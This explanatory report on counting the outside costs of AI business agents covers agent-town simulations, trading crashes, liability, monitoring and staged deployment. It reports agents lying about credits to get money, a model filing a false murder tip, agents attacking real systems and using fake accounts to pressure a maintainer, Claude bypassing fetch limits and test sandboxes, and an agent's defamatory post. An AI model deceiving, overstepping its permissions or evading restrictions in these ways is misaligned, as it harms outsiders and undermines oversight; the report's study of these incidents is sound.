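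The Claude town had no crime, and its agents passed many laws, with 98% of votes in favour. It also had the most confirmed cases of deception, with 18 compared with between 0 and 12 in the other towns. In these cases, an agent told others it had no credits and would shut down unless they sent it some, when the town's ledger showed it still had credits. Akkil and colleagues used an AI model to find possible lies and then checked them against the records. In the mixed town, the model flagged 28 statements, and the checks confirmed only 12 as deception. Some of the others were true reports of theft or arson, which an assessor relying on the model alone would have counted as lies.

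Models behaved differently when they shared a town with other models, which is the most relevant result for cascades. Grok agents committed 10 crimes in 2,277 actions in the mixed town, compared with about 105 expected at their rate in a Grok-only town. Akkil and colleagues call such changes "normative drift" and suggest that agents partly adopt the standards of those around them. If so, testing a model among copies of itself may not predict how it will behave among other companies' agents.

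Living among other models may not fully explain why Grok agents behaved differently in the two towns. The mixed town had only three Grok agents (a scientist, an intelligence specialist and a capability architect), while the figure for the Grok town covers all ten roles. A fairer comparison would use the same three roles in both towns. The Grok town also collapsed within four days, and agents may behave differently when their town is collapsing. The evidence that Claude agents picked up bad habits is much weaker, because only one of the two agents committed any crimes, and it committed three, out of 8,168 actions by the two combined.

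The model did not fully determine how an agent behaved. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 crimes, but the third committed only three, even though its instructions as "conflict mediator" told it to "manufacture productive conflict" and suggested physical confrontations. The standard instructions in every town also listed punching as a way to gain influence, while noting that it was criminal. The crime figures therefore show how models handled mixed signals, and they would probably be lower with instructions written for a shop.

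Crime levels in the five towns had clearly separated within the first week, and by then the eventual outcomes were largely settled. Akkil and colleagues therefore think early records could predict how a group of agents will turn out. Such a forecast would be very useful to an owner deciding whether to continue a trial, but nobody has yet tested one on new towns. With only five towns, it is easy to find an early sign that matches the outcomes once they are known.

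Other limits make the results hard to apply to business. The town resembles a game, and three of the four models were cheap versions that newer ones have since overtaken. Emergence AI was testing its own platform. It ran each town several times and says the broad outcomes were consistent, but it published figures for only one representative run of each. The study did not trace crimes back to earlier crimes, so it gives no estimate of R.

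### Two failures in automated trading

Stock markets have used automated traders for much longer than shops have used AI agents, and regulators have investigated the traders' failures in detail. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, according to Hammond and colleagues. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) gives the findings of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC.

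Bad economic news from Europe had already made traders nervous, and buyers were scarce. One firm then used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth over $4 billion in total. The program aimed to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, describes how traders who profit from price differences between markets spread the disruption to other exchanges within minutes.

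An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the futures for five seconds. According to CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, the pause gave traders time to enter and change orders, and prices recovered. Hammond and colleagues note that high-speed traders made the crash worse, but that later studies did not find that these traders had caused it.

The failure at Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, began with one server. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains that a technician installed new trading software on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still had an old function that the firm had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that had once switched it on. A change made after 2003 had also disabled the part that told the old function to stop when it had filled an order, and nobody had tested the function since.

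On 1 August 2012, customers' orders reached the eighth server and it began trading without stopping. It turned 212 orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The other seven servers worked correctly, so a test of one server chosen at random would have had a seven in eight chance of finding nothing wrong. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

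Knight's trades also moved prices for everybody else. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Some outsiders paid more than they should have and others less. One faulty program did great damage by repeating the same mistake. This was hardly a cascade in the sense of R, because the SEC does not describe other firms' systems failing in turn.

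Several features of these failures could recur among shop agents. An agent may respond to orders or prices without detecting that another agent's error produced them, as the selling program responded to volume. A fleet owner may update most agents and miss a few. Warnings will fail if they go to an inbox nobody reads. A brief pause may be enough for people or other agents to correct a price.

Speed is the clearest difference. A shop agent takes seconds or minutes over each step and its deliveries take days, so people have more time to intervene. But slow errors can be harder to notice. Knight knew within the hour that something was badly wrong, whereas a wholesaler might take weeks to realise that demand for oat milk had not really fallen. An exchange can also halt all trading in a contract and consult a complete record afterwards, but nobody can do the equivalent for thousands of shops that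 deal by email.

Unlike Knight's software, a language-model agent that receives an order for ten times the usual amount may ask whether it is a mistake. It may also invent a convincing reason for the order and pass that reason on, making the error harder for the next agent to spot.

### Official warnings and real cases

Financial authorities have mostly warned about AI agents acting alike. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, warned that firms using similar AI models could take similar positions and make a market shock worse by reacting in the same way. It also said a trading model could learn that it profits from crises and act to make them more likely. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage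 of monitoring how firms use AI. Neither body described a crash that AI agents had already caused.

There appears to be no documented case of a cascade among language-model agents run by separate businesses. This is only weak evidence that the risk is low, because few such agents deal with each other yet, and a cascade that passed through orders and prices might look like ordinary changes in trade.

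The closest real example is the grandiose overnight conversations between Claudius and Seymour Cash, two agents in the same small business in Project Vend. Because both ran on the same model, each might have drifted towards such language with any talkative partner. Anthropic could test this by having a copy of Claudius talk overnight with a program that sends only short, dull replies about stock.

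## Counting the costs that fall on others

When a shop agent's false stock count leaves a café without oat milk, the café loses sales and some of its customers go without a latte. Neither loss appears in the shop's accounts. An assessor who has traced the error's effects to the café still has to estimate the losses there and work out whether a human shopkeeper would have made the same mistake.

After the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic called effects like these the "externalities of autonomy". It warned that odd behaviour like Claudius's could distress an agent's customers and coworkers, and that an agent that turned on its suppliers as quickly as Claudius did could put legitimate businesses at risk. It also mentioned the effect on jobs and the possibility that criminals would fund themselves with money-making agents. Before measuring any of this, an assessor has to decide whose losses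 to count.

### Deciding which losses to count

Many of the losses an agent causes are not externalities. For example, only the shop lost money on Claudius's tungsten cubes. When a startup paid the Stockholm café to name a pastry after it, both sides agreed to the deal, and the payment only transferred money from one to the other. If an agent runs a better shop and draws customers from a rival, the rival loses trade, but the customers who switched are better off.

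| Who is affected | An outside cost | Not an outside cost |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Paying into an account the agent invented | Paying a high price that the shop displayed |
| Staff | An unpaid early start caused by a bad order | Working agreed hours for agreed pay |
| Suppliers | Time spent on mistaken "emergency" emails | A discount given after honest bargaining |
| Rivals | Answering a false complaint from the agent | Losing customers to a cheaper shop |
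| Website owners | Repairs after the agent breaks into a system | An ordinary visit to a public page |
| The public | Police time spent on an invented report | Officials' time spent on a normal permit application |

Customers who agree to a purchase don't agree to everything the agent does. For a time, Claudius told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up. If a customer's money went to a stranger as a result, the loss would be an outside cost unless the shop refunded it.

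Some transfers happen without real consent. In Andon Labs' simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 got a lower price by lying to a supplier. With a real supplier, the owner would gain what the supplier lost, and the total for society would not change. Counting only that total would also treat theft as costless, so an assessor should record such transfers in a separate column instead of letting the gain cancel the loss. These transfers can also create a cost for society later, when suppliers start checking what their customers tell them.

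Price-fixing, which agents also attempted in those simulations, causes both a transfer and a true loss. Suppose a drink costs $2 to supply and would sell for $2 under competition, but the sellers' agents agree on $2.50. Sales fall from 100 bottles a day to 80. The remaining buyers pay the sellers $40 more a day. Customers also lose about $5 of value a day on the 20 bottles they no longer buy (assuming that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises), and nobody gains that $5.

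Lost jobs are harder to classify. Economists usually treat a worker replaced by a cheaper method like a rival who loses trade, because the owner or the customers gain from the lower cost. But the worker's loss may be larger than anything else in the record, and the people who gain seldom compensate them for it. It makes sense to report job losses separately, so that readers can see them whether or not they think the total should include them.

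The record should also include benefits. If an agent keeps a shop open late, for instance, people walking home may feel safer on a lit street. Customers may also value their purchases at more than they pay. This isn't an externality, but any total of costs and benefits to society should include it. Benefits should meet the same standard of evidence as costs, since almost any agent might have helped somebody.

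### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups these actions into four kinds. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data whose owner required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get round limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. The harm to outsiders probably varies a great deal among the four. A server's owner has to check for damage, and an unpaid fee takes value from the data's owner without consent, whereas the shortened links mainly got round a restriction on Claude itself.

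The best-documented case involves Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it filled in the tip form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page gave none. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions banned logins, purchases and destructive submissions but "did not rule out form submissions".

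Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not known about it until then. They found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. It had never reached the centre that vets tips. The police saw no sign that anyone had breached their systems.

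The known harm is therefore small, mostly the time the police spent in October searching their records, checking their systems and meeting Anthropic. The possible harm was much larger, because a false sighting could have used up days of detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person. The police also pointed out that unsolved cases involve grieving families. An assessor should record both the known and the possible harm, and note that a spam filter happened to prevent the latter.

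A conventional program for testing websites might have submitted the form too, but such programs often fill boxes with dummy text like "test test test", which a police officer would recognise at once. Claude's message was more dangerous because it was plausible. A person doing the same job would probably have noticed that the page was about a murder and stopped.

### A security test that reached real people

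The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a more serious incident that same month. It gave agents a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally block harmful cyber activity. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

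In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) notes that the project did not accept the code, and AISI concluded that the incident caused no real-world harm. An outside-cost record would still include at least the time that somebody presumably spent dealing with the submission and the messages about it. If the project had accepted the code, everyone who installed the software could have received it.

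AISI discovered the incident on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. Its monitoring was not designed to watch the test as it ran. The people affected could not have known that a government test was the source.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) affected real people and organisations, as did one of the other 79 runs. The 21% rate is for one model attempting a nearly impossible challenge with its safeguards off, so it is not a valid estimate for a shop agent. But a shop agent with a sales target it cannot meet may also look for ways round the rules, and assessors can test this by giving it such a target in a simulation.

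In August, AISI was unsure how far the agents understood that their actions were real. It later replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person. The attack rate did not fall, which suggests that the model did not attack only because it thought everything was fictional.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, outside any laboratory test, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the library, closed the proposal. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

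Shambaugh, the project's maintainer, saw the post quickly because the agent sent the link to the project. The post harmed his reputation and took up his time, and the harm was hard to reverse because a post can stay in search results and archives after its author removes it. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes a second harm, in which the news site Ars Technica covered the dispute and quoted Shambaugh saying things he had never said. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. Shambaugh guesses that the reporters used a chatbot that could not open his blog, which blocks AI agents, and that the chatbot made up plausible quotations instead.

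The invented quotations would not exist without the original attack, but the journalists could have prevented them by checking. An assessor should record them as a separate harm with its own cause. Attributing all the harm to MJ Rathbun would make that agent look more harmful and hide a fault in how a newsroom used another AI system.

The person running the agent later came forward anonymously. According to a copy of Shambaugh's follow-up on Longterm Wiki, they described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They did not explain why they had left the agent running for six days after it published the attack. Those six days matter to any measure of detection time because the agent could have caused more harm of the same kind for nearly a week, even though the victim knew about the attack almost at once.

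Rejected human contributors sometimes write angry posts too, so the attack alone doesn't prove that agents behave worse. Agents differ more from people in how many contributions they submit. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* describes a "tidal wave" of AI-generated code that matplotlib's volunteers must handle. If a project receives 30 such proposals in a week and each takes 20 minutes to review, its volunteers lose ten hours, even if every author is polite.

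The proposed speed improvement might have helped matplotlib's users a little, but the project had labelled the task as a good first one and reserved it for human contributors. Such tasks give newcomers practice, and some newcomers go on to do much more for a project. The improvement was probably worth less than the chance for somebody to learn.

### What a study should record

| Item | What to write down |
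|---|---|
| Exposure | Agent-days, and the number of messages, orders and forms sent |
| Severity | Money, hours and other harm to each person affected |
| Who paid | Who bore the cost first, and anyone who later compensated them |
| Time to detection | Dates of the action, its discovery and the notice to the victim |
| Reversibility | What remains after somebody corrects the mistake |
| Cleaning up | Hours that each party spent after the discovery |
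| Alternative | What a person or simpler software would have done in the same job |

A count of harms has to be divided by agent-days to give a daily rate, because ten complaints about an agent in ten days is a much worse record than ten in 10,000 days. The daily rate alone can also mislead, because some agents do far more in a day than others. Suppose a human shop manager sends ten messages a day and 2% of them waste the recipient's time, while an agent sends 100 a day and 1% do. Each of the agent's messages is half as likely to waste the recipient's time, but the agent wastes somebody's time once a day on average, compared with once every five days for the manager. Reporting the rate per message as well as the rate per day shows that the extra burden comes from the number of messages the agent sends.

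Severity is easiest to record in the units in which people experience it. For example, a supplier might lose 40 minutes, and a customer might lose $20 and a night's sleep. The assessor can later convert the minutes into money at a stated wage, and others can redo the calculation with a different wage. Lost sleep, or a family's distress at a false lead in a murder case, may have no sensible price. A study should describe such harms beside the monetary total, because leaving them out treats them as worth zero.

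Compensation changes who bears a cost without removing it. If the shop refunds a customer's $20, the $20 becomes the shop's private loss, but the hour the customer spent getting the refund is still an outside cost. Cleaning up can also involve both private and outside costs. Anthropic spent its own money searching for further incidents, but police and website owners had to spend theirs too.

Assessors must keep counting harms after a trial ends, because some come to light slowly. Suppose a shop trial lasts 90 days, harms occur at a steady rate, and each takes 72 days to come to light, as the false tip did. On the last day, the assessors will know only about harms from the first 18 days, or 20% of the total. If they wait another 72 days before publishing, they can include the rest.

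We should count only the harm an agent causes beyond what a person or simpler software would have caused doing the same job over the same period. The comparison should also include harms the agent avoids, such as a supplier going unpaid because a tired manager forgot. It should include a simple reordering program too, since that might keep the shelves full while writing only to the wholesaler.

### Harms that victims don't connect with an agent

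A complaint about an agent requires somebody to notice the harm, realise that an agent caused it, and report it to someone who keeps a record. Suppose agents cause 1,000 harms in a year. Victims notice 60% of them, recognise an agent's part in 30% of those, and report 10% of the ones they recognise. The record will contain 18 harms. If a new rule makes agents identify themselves and victims then recognise 90% instead of 30%, the number of recorded harms will rise to 54, although agents do no more harm than before. A rise in recorded incidents may therefore reflect better detection.

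Real cases suggest that the gaps are large. Between April and July 2026, Claude models gained access to three companies' systems during security tests that Anthropic believed had no connection to the internet. Two of the companies did not notice (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*). The Philadelphia police had a record of the false tip but did not know what it was.

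Victims can also make the opposite mistake and blame an agent for something a person did. PC Gamer notes that people copied by hand some of the AI-generated code sent to matplotlib. A maintainer may be unable to tell whether an agent or a person sent such a submission.

The developer's logs can reveal harms that victims miss, but searching them thoroughly is hard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found the three break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. The search overlooked a set of transcripts in which Claude also had access. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found those transcripts and, in them, a fourth incident that had gone undiscovered since January.

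Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but both searches relied on AI to recognise the problem. If Claude tends to overlook one kind of harm, both searches could have missed it.

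Two independent searches can give an estimate of how many harms both missed. Suppose an AI reviewer finds 30 harms in an agent's logs, and a survey of the people the agent dealt with finds 20, six of which the reviewer also found. The reviewer therefore found 30% of the harms in the survey. If it found the same share of all harms, the total is 100, although the two lists together contain only 44. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to find the same conspicuous cases.

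A survey can also measure losses of time too small for anyone to report. The assessor chooses 200 of the agent's outgoing messages at random, contacts the recipients, and asks how much time each message wasted. If the average is three minutes and the agent sent 10,000 messages, it wasted about 500 hours. Some recipients won't answer and others will guess, so the figure will be rough. The survey also takes up outsiders' time, which is a reason to keep the sample small and pay people for answering.

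### A worked ledger

In this invented example, a shop agent earns its owner $50 a day after expenses. We assume for now that this $50 is new value and not profit taken from other shops. On 1% of days, the agent causes $2,000 of damage to outsiders, perhaps by sending a supplier's truck to the wrong city. On one day in 10,000, it causes them $500,000 of damage.

| Entry | Chance per day | Amount | Average per day |
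|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's profit | Every day | $50 | +$50 |
| Smaller outside cost | 1 in 100 | $2,000 | −$20 |
| Large outside cost | 1 in 10,000 | $500,000 | −$50 |
| Total for society | | | −$20 |

The business looks healthy in the owner's accounts, but society loses $20 a day. More than two-thirds of the cost to others comes from an event that a single agent would cause about once every 27 years.

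A trial of 3,000 agent-days would measure the smaller cost quite well, since it would produce about 30 cases. But it would have about a 74% chance (0.9999^3000) of missing the large cost, and the assessor would then report that society gains $30 a day. If the large loss happened once during the trial, the assessor would report a loss of about $137 a day. A trial of this length is therefore unlikely to give an answer near the true figure of −$20 a day.

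The assessor can instead ask how rare the large loss must be for the agent to do more good than harm. Subtracting the smaller cost leaves $30 a day, and $30 divided by $500,000 is 6 in 100,000. Any higher daily chance of the large loss makes the total negative. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is below this level, a trial would need about 50,000 agent-days without a large loss. After 3,000 such days, the upper limit is still about 1 in 1,000, and at that rate the large loss would cost others an average of $500 a day.

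Few owners could run a trial of 50,000 agent-days. A fleet of 1,000 agents would complete it in 50 days, but given the probabilities in the ledger, it would also cause a large loss about every ten days. Near misses, such as a dangerous order that a human reviewer blocked, happen more often than disasters, so an assessor who studied them could need less real use. To forecast disasters from near misses, the assessor would still have to estimate how often the reviewer would fail.

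Changing the assumptions can change the result as much as collecting more data can. If $30 of the $50 comes from rivals' lost profits and customers are no better off, the agent creates only $20 of new value, and society's loss rises to $50 a day. With the original figures, if customers value the agent's longer opening hours at $25 a day more than they pay, society gains $5 a day.

The comparison changes again if the agent replaces a human manager. Suppose the manager would leave the owner $30 a day after wages and cause $10 a day in outside costs. Society would gain $20 a day with the manager and lose $20 a day with the agent. Replacing the manager would therefore make the owner $20 a day richer and society $40 a day poorer, before counting the manager's lost job. But if the manager would have caused $100 a day in outside costs, society would be better off with the agent, even though the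 agent still causes a net loss.

### What existing data leave out

No public source holds all the entries for such a ledger. Incident databases start from news reports. Entries in the AI Incident Database list the alleged developer and deployer of a system, the parties it allegedly harmed, the date and the number of reports. One entry from May 2026 includes "judicial integrity" among the harmed parties. That label may fairly describe what the incident damaged, but it doesn't identify a person or organisation whose lost hours an assessor could count.

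The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that separates AI incidents, in which harm occurred, from AI hazards, in which it plausibly could. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude Source Code Leak Reveals Ambitious AI Agent Capabilities* (2026) lists businesses and the general public as the affected groups and economic and reputational damage as the types of harm. For severity, it gives a category, "AI hazard", rather than an amount. AI also writes some of the monitor's text, including the summary at the top of OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), so a mistake in the news can pass into the database unnoticed. For example, The Straits Times listed the White House among the organisations affected by Claude's actions on real websites, but Anthropic had said that it briefed the White House about those actions. A database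 built from that article could wrongly record the White House as a victim.

News coverage also favours strange stories. A false murder tip gets international attention, while a thousand unnecessary emails to wholesalers get none. The number of reports about an incident therefore measures public interest and is a poor guide to the damage. Assessors can still use these databases to find kinds of harm they hadn't considered, and then include them in a simulation or survey. The databases can't be used to estimate how common those harms are, because they don't record how many agents ran without causing any.

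Developers have much better information about exposure. The Anthropic Economic Index, for example, studies how people's conversations with Claude correspond to tasks in the economy. It can show that many people use AI to write to suppliers, but it doesn't cover the suppliers who receive the letters. A developer may not even see everything an agent does. The operator of MJ Rathbun switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see all of the agent's activity.

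Dividing by a large total can also make an agent look safer than it is. Four serious incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but three incidents in the 141,000 transcripts that Anthropic searched first is one in 47,000, about 2,500 times as high. Most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so Claude had little chance to harm outsiders in those runs. A useful rate includes only runs in which the agent could have affected outsiders, and ideally accounts for how long each run lasted.

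Developers also decide what to publish about their own models. OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September 2026, according to Fortune, and Anthropic's account followed in October. Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but without the names, nobody else can ask the organisations what the incidents cost them.

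Laws that require companies to report incidents remove some of this choice, but they set a high threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. The false tip would probably not have met either definition. The deadlines in both laws also start only when the company learns of an incident, so they would not have shortened the 72 days it took Anthropic to find the tip.

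Because of the thresholds, regulators don't have to read about every bad email, but small losses can add up to a large one. If each of 1,000 shop agents wastes ten minutes of an outsider's time every day, outsiders lose about 167 hours a day. At $30 an hour, that is roughly $1.8 million a year. None of the people affected has lost enough to complain, and neither law requires the agents' owners to report the loss.

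## Setting limits and deciding who pays

Once an assessor has estimated how often an agent fails and what each failure costs, the owner usually decides how many agents to run, how long to let them run unsupervised and what they may do without asking. If those decisions turn out badly, the owner usually pays only part of the cost.

### From 10 agents to 1,000

Suppose a company employs one person to repair its shop agents' serious mistakes, and that person can handle one every ten days. With 10 agents, each can make a serious mistake on at most 1% of days. With 1,000 agents, the limit falls to 0.01%, so each agent must fail 100 times less often.

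The acceptable failure rate falls as the fleet grows because the company still has only one repairer. Profit alone would not require a lower rate. If an agent earns $50 a day and a failure costs $2,000, the agent breaks even at a daily failure rate of 2.5%, whatever the size of the fleet. An owner should therefore identify what will not grow with the fleet, such as the repair staff, the cash reserve, or the patience of a wholesaler that serves every shop.

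Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 agent-days without a failure, or more than eight years for ten agents. The company can get there much sooner by adding agents as failure-free agent-days accumulate. At that confidence level, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of failure-free agent-days, so the company can run one agent for every 30 it has collected.

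| 30-day period | Agents running | Clean agent-days by the end | Upper limit on daily failure rate | Agents this allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 600 | 0.5% | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 1,200 | 0.25% | 40 |
| 4 | 40 | 2,400 | 0.13% | 80 |
| 5 | 80 | 4,800 | 0.06% | 160 |
| 6 | 160 | 9,600 | 0.03% | 320 |
| 7 | 320 | 19,200 | 0.016% | 640 |
| 8 | 640 | 38,400 | 0.008% | 1,280 |

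If nothing goes wrong, the company passes 30,000 agent-days during the eighth period. In the first period it has no evidence, so a person should approve every important action.

At least one failure is likely before a fleet completes 30,000 agent-days. A fleet that fails at 0.01% a day has only a 5% chance of completing them without a failure, and even a fleet ten times as reliable would have a failure about one time in four. The plan should therefore state what happens after a failure. With one failure, the company needs about 47,000 agent-days to support the same limit, and with two it needs about 63,000. Allowing one extension raises the chance of approving a fleet that fails at 0.01% a day from 5% to about 8%. Further extensions raise it more, so the owner should fix their number in advance.

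Operators also need a separate record of each new model's behaviour. The top score on Vending-Bench 2 went to a different model at least four times between February and November 2026, so an operator with an eight-month plan may well change models before the plan ends. The operator of a large fleet can try a new model in 100 of its shops and collect 3,000 agent-days of records in a month.

The table assumes that agents fail independently, so the owner should also ask what would happen if all of them failed on the same day. If restarting one agent takes someone half an hour, restarting 1,000 takes 500 hours of work. A company that could not survive such a day should limit itself to fewer agents, no matter how few failures it has had.

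### Longer runs and wider powers

Leaving agents alone for longer makes each failure more expensive. If a failing agent does $20 of damage an hour until somebody checks on it, the average delay with daily checks is 12 hours, which causes $240 of damage. With weekly checks, the average delay is 84 hours and the damage is $1,680. An owner who moves from daily to weekly checks therefore needs a failure rate one-seventh as high to keep the same average loss, and evidence for that lower rate should come from agents that ran for at least a week.

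An agent's powers can grow in stages too, starting with actions that are easy to undo. A shop might use these:

| Stage | The agent may do alone | A person must approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Change prices within a range, draft messages | Every order, payment and outside message |
| 2 | Place small orders that it can cancel | Larger orders, new suppliers |
| 3 | Pay known suppliers up to a daily cap | Contracts, messages to strangers |
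| 4 | Write to new suppliers | Dismissals, reports to the police, legal agreements |

Some actions should stay in the right-hand column permanently, because a wrong dismissal or a false police report is too harmful to risk for the sake of collecting evidence. Caps on what agents can spend or promise should apply to the whole fleet as well as to each agent, since 1,000 agents with a cap of $100 a day each can spend $100,000 in a day on the same mistake.

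The owner should write the stopping rule before the trial starts, when nobody has profits to protect. One severe event, such as an agent threatening a supplier, should be enough to stop the trial. The rule also needs a limit on smaller failures. If the accepted rate is 0.1% per agent per day, the owner should expect three failures among 100 agents in 30 days. At that rate, eight or more would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so eight is a reasonable limit.

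Switching an agent off can hurt customers who are waiting for goods they have paid for. A better way to stop it is to block new commitments immediately and give a person a list of the open ones.

### What to watch and when to raise an alarm

Most control software checks each action against a list of rules. *From Admission to Invariants*, a 2026 paper by Fernandez, proves that such checks cannot establish whether an agent still behaves as it did when its owner approved it. Two histories can consist entirely of permitted actions even though only one matches the agent's original pattern, and a monitor that records only whether a rule was broken cannot tell them apart.

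In one of Fernandez's simulations, the share of low-risk actions fell from 72% to 26% although the agent broke no rules. A monitor that compared the agent's recent actions with a record of its first steps detected different kinds of drift 9 to 258 steps after they began. The experiments were small, and most of the drift was scripted. In the simulation where low-risk actions fell, the monitor's score rose only from 0.15 to 0.22, so somebody still has to decide how large a rise matters. The monitor would also flag an agent that had sensibly changed how it ran a shop for Christmas.

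An owner should watch for broken rules, changes from the agent's early behaviour, differences between its account of the business and outside records, and the warning signs that appear in failing runs. The owner should also track complaints from suppliers and customers, because they may reveal harm that the agent's records leave out.

Choosing an alarm threshold means weighing false alarms against late detection. Suppose 1,000 agents each get a daily score for unusual behaviour. Healthy agents' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while failing agents' scores average 3. One agent starts failing each day. Each false alarm costs the owner $30 in staff time. A failing agent costs the owner $200 a day and outsiders $1,800 a day until it triggers an alarm.

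| Alarm threshold | False alarms per day | Average days to catch a failing agent | Daily cost to the owner | Daily cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | 1.2 | $920 | $3,060 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2 | $440 | $4,040 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 6.3 | $1,260 | $12,610 |

Of these three thresholds, the owner does best with 3 and society with 2. Even a careful, honest owner could choose 3, because the $1,800 does not appear in the owner's accounts.

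At a threshold of 2, about 23 of every 24 alarms are false, and staff may stop reading them. At Knight Capital, nobody acted on 97 warning emails. The owner could attach a minor automatic response to the low threshold, such as holding large payments for an hour, and call a person only at the higher one. Real scores won't follow a bell curve, so the owner should set thresholds using records from both ordinary and busy weeks.

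Daily thresholds are poor at catching slow changes. If an agent's average score rises from 0 to 1 and stays there, a threshold of 3 takes about 44 days to catch it. A cumulative alarm catches the same change in about ten days, with slightly fewer false alarms. Each day it adds the score minus 0.5 to a running total, which is kept at or above zero, and it sounds when the total reaches 5.

### Whether early behaviour predicts later behaviour

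Staged expansion would be much cheaper if an agent's first few days showed how it would behave in its third month. This may be possible, since the towns in Emergence World had clearly diverged within a week. But nobody recognised any warning before Claudius broke down, and an agent cannot lose a rule through compaction before its first compaction. Chen and colleagues leave open whether any general theory can predict reliability over long runs. They also found that a single pass or fail result is less informative as tasks get longer, so a forecast would probably need a record of the agent's steps.

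An experiment could show whether an agent's early behaviour predicts failure in a particular kind of business. Researchers would run 200 simulated shops for 60 days each, use half of them to find early signs of failure, and publish forecasts for the other half based only on the first three days. The model fees would be roughly $3,400 to $27,000 at Andon Labs' prices for a simulated year.

The forecasts would have to beat a simple guess. If 20% of agents fail, giving every agent a 20% chance of failure produces a Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, of 0.16. If the early record correctly divides the agents into a half with a 5% risk and a half with a 35% risk, the score improves to about 0.14. An owner who kept only the safer half would avoid most of the failures, even though the score improves only slightly. If agents with good first days failed later just as often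 as the others, early behaviour would not help predict failure, and the long runs would still be necessary.

The researchers should then repeat the test with another model and another kind of shop. They would also have to let agents that look bad continue, which is a reason to use a simulation. Real owners replace such agents, so field records cannot show what those agents would have done next.

### Why owners deploy too much and check too little

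In the alarm example, the owner checks too little because of the gap between private and total costs. The same gap leads companies to run too many agents. Suppose each agent causes outsiders an average of $70 of damage a day, as in the worked ledger, and a company could put four agents into shops where they would earn $120, $90, $50 and $20 a day. The company profits from all four. If the earnings are new value, society gains only from the first two.

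Some owners will hold back because they care about their neighbours or their reputation, but a competitor who doesn't hold back will have lower costs. Each possible remedy is meant to make the owner take the $70 into account, and each has a serious weakness.

### Liability

Strict liability is attractive because if owners must pay for all the harm their agents cause, the company in the example will choose the two good shops without anyone telling it to. The victim does not have to prove carelessness. Under negligence, an owner pays only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. That encourages checking, but the owner can still run too many agents because he or she does not pay for the remaining harm.

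The strongest objection is that victims often cannot prove what happened. If they can prove one case in ten, an owner whose agent does $2,000 of damage expects to pay only $200. Courts could multiply the damages by ten, but then what an owner paid would depend on which victims happened to keep good records.

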